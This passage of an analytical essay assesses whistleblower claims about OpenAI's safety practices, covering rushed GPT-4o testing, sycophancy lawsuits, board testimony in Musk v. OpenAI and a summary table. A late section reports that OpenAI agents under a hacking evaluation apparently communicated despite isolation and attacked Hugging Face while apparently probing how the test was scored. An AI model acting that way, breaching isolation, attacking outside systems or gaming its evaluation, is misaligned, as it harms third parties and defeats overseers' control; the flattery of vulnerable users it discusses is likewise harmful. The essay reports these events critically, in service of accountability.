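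These accounts largely agree that the testing was hurried, but they disagree about whether the hurry made it worse, which is harder to settle. OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-4o that August, three months after the launch, and rated the model below the level that would have barred its release. That rating could be right even if the process was poor. An investigator would want to know which tests staff had planned, which they dropped or shortened, and whether anyone asked for more time.

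Warren's office repeated the allegation in its August letter, quoting a former employee who had described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. The quotation appears in a passage about GPT-4o but doesn't mention the model, so it may refer to something else and may not be further evidence about this launch.

The allegation reached the courts in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had compressed months of planned safety work into one week to launch before Google announced its own products. Their complaint quotes the employee's remark about the party. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death.

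Seven more suits followed in November. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs' press release accused OpenAI of knowingly launching GPT-4o too early, after people inside the company had warned that it was manipulative and "dangerously sycophantic." A sycophantic model flatters users and agrees with them even when it shouldn't.

A judge can let a case proceed without deciding whether its allegations are true, so none of this is a court finding. A remark that appears in both a newspaper and a lawsuit may still come from only one employee. But the insiders gave the families specific facts to plead, such as how long OpenAI's staff spent testing GPT-4o, which outsiders could hardly have known.

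The hurried tests that the Post described covered catastrophic risks such as help with weapons, but the families suing OpenAI blame the model for manipulating vulnerable people. Even if the families proved that OpenAI had rushed those tests, they would still have to show that better testing would have caught the behavior they say hurt their relatives.

OpenAI has admitted something closer to the families' claim, but about a later version of GPT-4o. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering. The following month it acknowledged that the model's behavior had seemed slightly off to some expert testers, and that it had released the update anyway because other results looked good. OpenAI therefore overrode a warning of this general kind once, but this doesn't establish what anyone had warned about before the original launch a year earlier.

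### Whether Altman was candid with the board

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications." The directors knew what he had told them, but at first they gave the public almost no examples. After Altman returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 it published a summary of the findings but not a full report. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or security, and said that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

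Musk's lawyers got sworn answers from many of the people involved. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that there was "no one single cause," according to Fortune (2026). She described a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight." Some explanations that circulated in 2023 were more dramatic. Warren's office, for example, had repeated a press report that the directors acted partly because they feared the company was commercializing advances before it understood the consequences.

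Tasha McCauley, another director, said in a recorded deposition, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman had also lied to another board member by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley knew firsthand what she wanted, but she would have needed the other board member to tell her what Altman had said.

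Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, supported an older complaint that the board was left out of the decision to release ChatGPT in 2022. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quoted her saying the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication." Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so OpenAI could reasonably question her neutrality. But The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that her testimony did not corroborate Musk's account of OpenAI's founding commitments, which suggests that she wasn't saying whatever would help him.

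Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made the most specific allegation about safety. She testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no," according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, released in late 2023, so this episode is separate from the test in India, although some accounts of the trial treat the two as one.

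Murati heard Altman's statement herself, but whether it was false depends on what the lawyers had told him. The key witness on that would be Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer.

### What cross-examination revealed about the memo

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time, had made the same allegation about GPT-4 Turbo in a 52-page memo to the independent directors before they dismissed Altman. He wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying." If the memo had leaked, it would have looked very damaging, because it included dozens of screenshots and came from a co-founder who had taken the risk of telling the board that its chief executive should go.

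OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about it in a deposition in October 2025. Sutskever said most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about the safety review, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through it. Some of his other information had come from a colleague through Murati. He hadn't checked it with the people concerned, because doing so "didn't occur" to him and he fully believed her. He now thought secondhand knowledge was useful mainly as "an invitation for further investigation."

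These answers show that Sutskever and Murati were not independent witnesses to the safety-board episode, since his account of it came from hers, but they don't show that the memo was wrong. DW reported that Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who called Altman untrustworthy, while The Next Web counted five witnesses who described him as dishonest. Some of those people had been relying on each other, so either number makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

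Discovery also clarified why Sutskever signed a letter asking for Altman's return days after voting to dismiss him. Outsiders could easily have taken the letter as a sign that he no longer believed his accusations. Under oath, Sutskever confirmed the memo and said he had backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati gave a similar reason for wanting Altman to stay, saying that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart."

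Other answers helped OpenAI. Sutskever said that the process leading to the dismissal had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. He also confirmed, as Reuters reported, that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, so he may have been quicker to notice evidence against Altman than in his favor. But he had little financial reason to damage OpenAI, because he still owned a stake in it that had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

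Altman conceded under cross-examination that he had "told the occasional lie," according to The Next Web. That admission is too general to confirm any particular claim. Several people who dealt with him directly now support the broader charge that he wasn't candid with the board, which is probably true. The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo is unresolved.

### How Musk v. OpenAI ended

The trial produced no finding on any of this. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's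 lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that the verdict was advisory, but that the judge agreed with it and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS.

OpenAI therefore won without disproving the witnesses' testimony about Altman. That testimony is still evidence, because the witnesses gave it under penalty of perjury and opposing lawyers could question them. But the jury didn't weigh it, so readers have to do so themselves.

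David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a nonprofit's board should not tolerate a chief executive who released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and lied about it. His answer was not evidence about OpenAI's conduct, because the question was hypothetical. As Piedmont Exedra explained, Musk's lawyer asked him to assume facts that the lawyer still had to prove.

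News reports of testimony can also mislead. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. Khaleej Times reports that she said this about Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony much better. Depositions have the advantage of being recorded, so someone can check which report is right.

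Safety came up in the case only because it was relevant to Altman's dismissal and OpenAI's mission. Sutskever's lawyer repeatedly objected that questions about the board were irrelevant, and OpenAI's lawyer pointed to a ruling that allowed them. When Musk's side complained that it had never received a second memo, which was about co-founder Greg Brockman, Sutskever's lawyer replied that nobody had asked for it. In a case mainly about a company's nonprofit status, lawyers have little reason to ask for its security logs or a record of how its safety researchers shared computing power.

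Musk tried to settle with Brockman days before the trial, according to Khaleej Times. A settlement would have prevented much of the live testimony, and the public would have heard much less.

### The Hugging Face attack as a third route

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face became public without a leak or a lawsuit. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking abilities. On August 26, OpenAI published a report on the incident, as did METR and Redwood Research.

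METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

No employee could have established those figures from memory, and a plaintiff would have needed years to obtain the logs. The reports came out about six weeks after the attack, whereas a jury heard Murati's and Sutskever's testimony two and a half years after Altman's dismissal.

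This route worked because the agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion and announced it. Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI, and after the announcement OpenAI would have taken a serious risk by hiding its own role. If the agents had misbehaved only on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI could have kept the matter private unless the law required a report or an employee spoke up.

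OpenAI also decided how much the outside researchers could see, and discovery or an insider would still be needed to establish when its staff first learned what the agents were doing.

The incident does support one of the broader claims in the 2024 letter. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that earlier failures had caused no catastrophe only because "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built," not because AI companies had adequate safety processes. In 2024 this was mostly a prediction. The attack, which OpenAI neither intended nor prevented, is better evidence than a search engine test in India, but one incident can't show how the company would handle a more dangerous model.

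### The claims and their outcomes

The table does not measure how often AI whistleblowers are right, because it includes only claims that could be checked against later evidence. Such evidence tends to emerge when a claim is specific, attracts attention and concerns a company that gets sued. Vaguer accusations, such as that OpenAI is reckless, would be much harder to score. Nearly all the evidence also concerns OpenAI, whose former employees have spoken out unusually often, so it is of very little use for judging other developers.

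| Claim | Who made it and how they could know | Company's answer | Later evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 went into use in India before its safety review | Kokotajlo, probably from colleagues; later Saunders too | Microsoft denied it, then reversed itself | Microsoft's admission; Campbell's sworn testimony | Confirmed, though OpenAI's own role is unclear |
| A hacker breached OpenAI in 2023 | Press report, repeated by Saunders and Kokotajlo | OpenAI said it had dealt with the breach and told its board | OpenAI's acknowledgment | Confirmed; its seriousness is disputed |
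| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Saunders, from working there | No detailed public answer | None that tests the claim | Unresolved |
| The Superalignment team didn't get the promised 20% of computing power | Leike described a shortage first-hand; anonymous sources described the shortfall against 20% | Altman said the promise covered safety work across the company | No published usage records | Shortage well supported; broken promise unresolved |
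| OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests | Anonymous employees, at least one from the testing team | OpenAI denied cutting corners but called the launch stressful | The families' lawsuits repeat the claim without proving it | Hurry confirmed; effect on safety unresolved |
| Altman was not candid with the board | Directors who dealt with him | OpenAI's review found a breakdown of trust that did not require his removal | Sworn testimony from Toner, McCauley, Murati and others | Well supported, but no court ruled on it |
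| Altman falsely said lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip safety review | Murati, who heard him; Sutskever, who relied on her | OpenAI's lawyer challenged Sutskever's lack of first-hand knowledge | Murati's sworn testimony | Unresolved |
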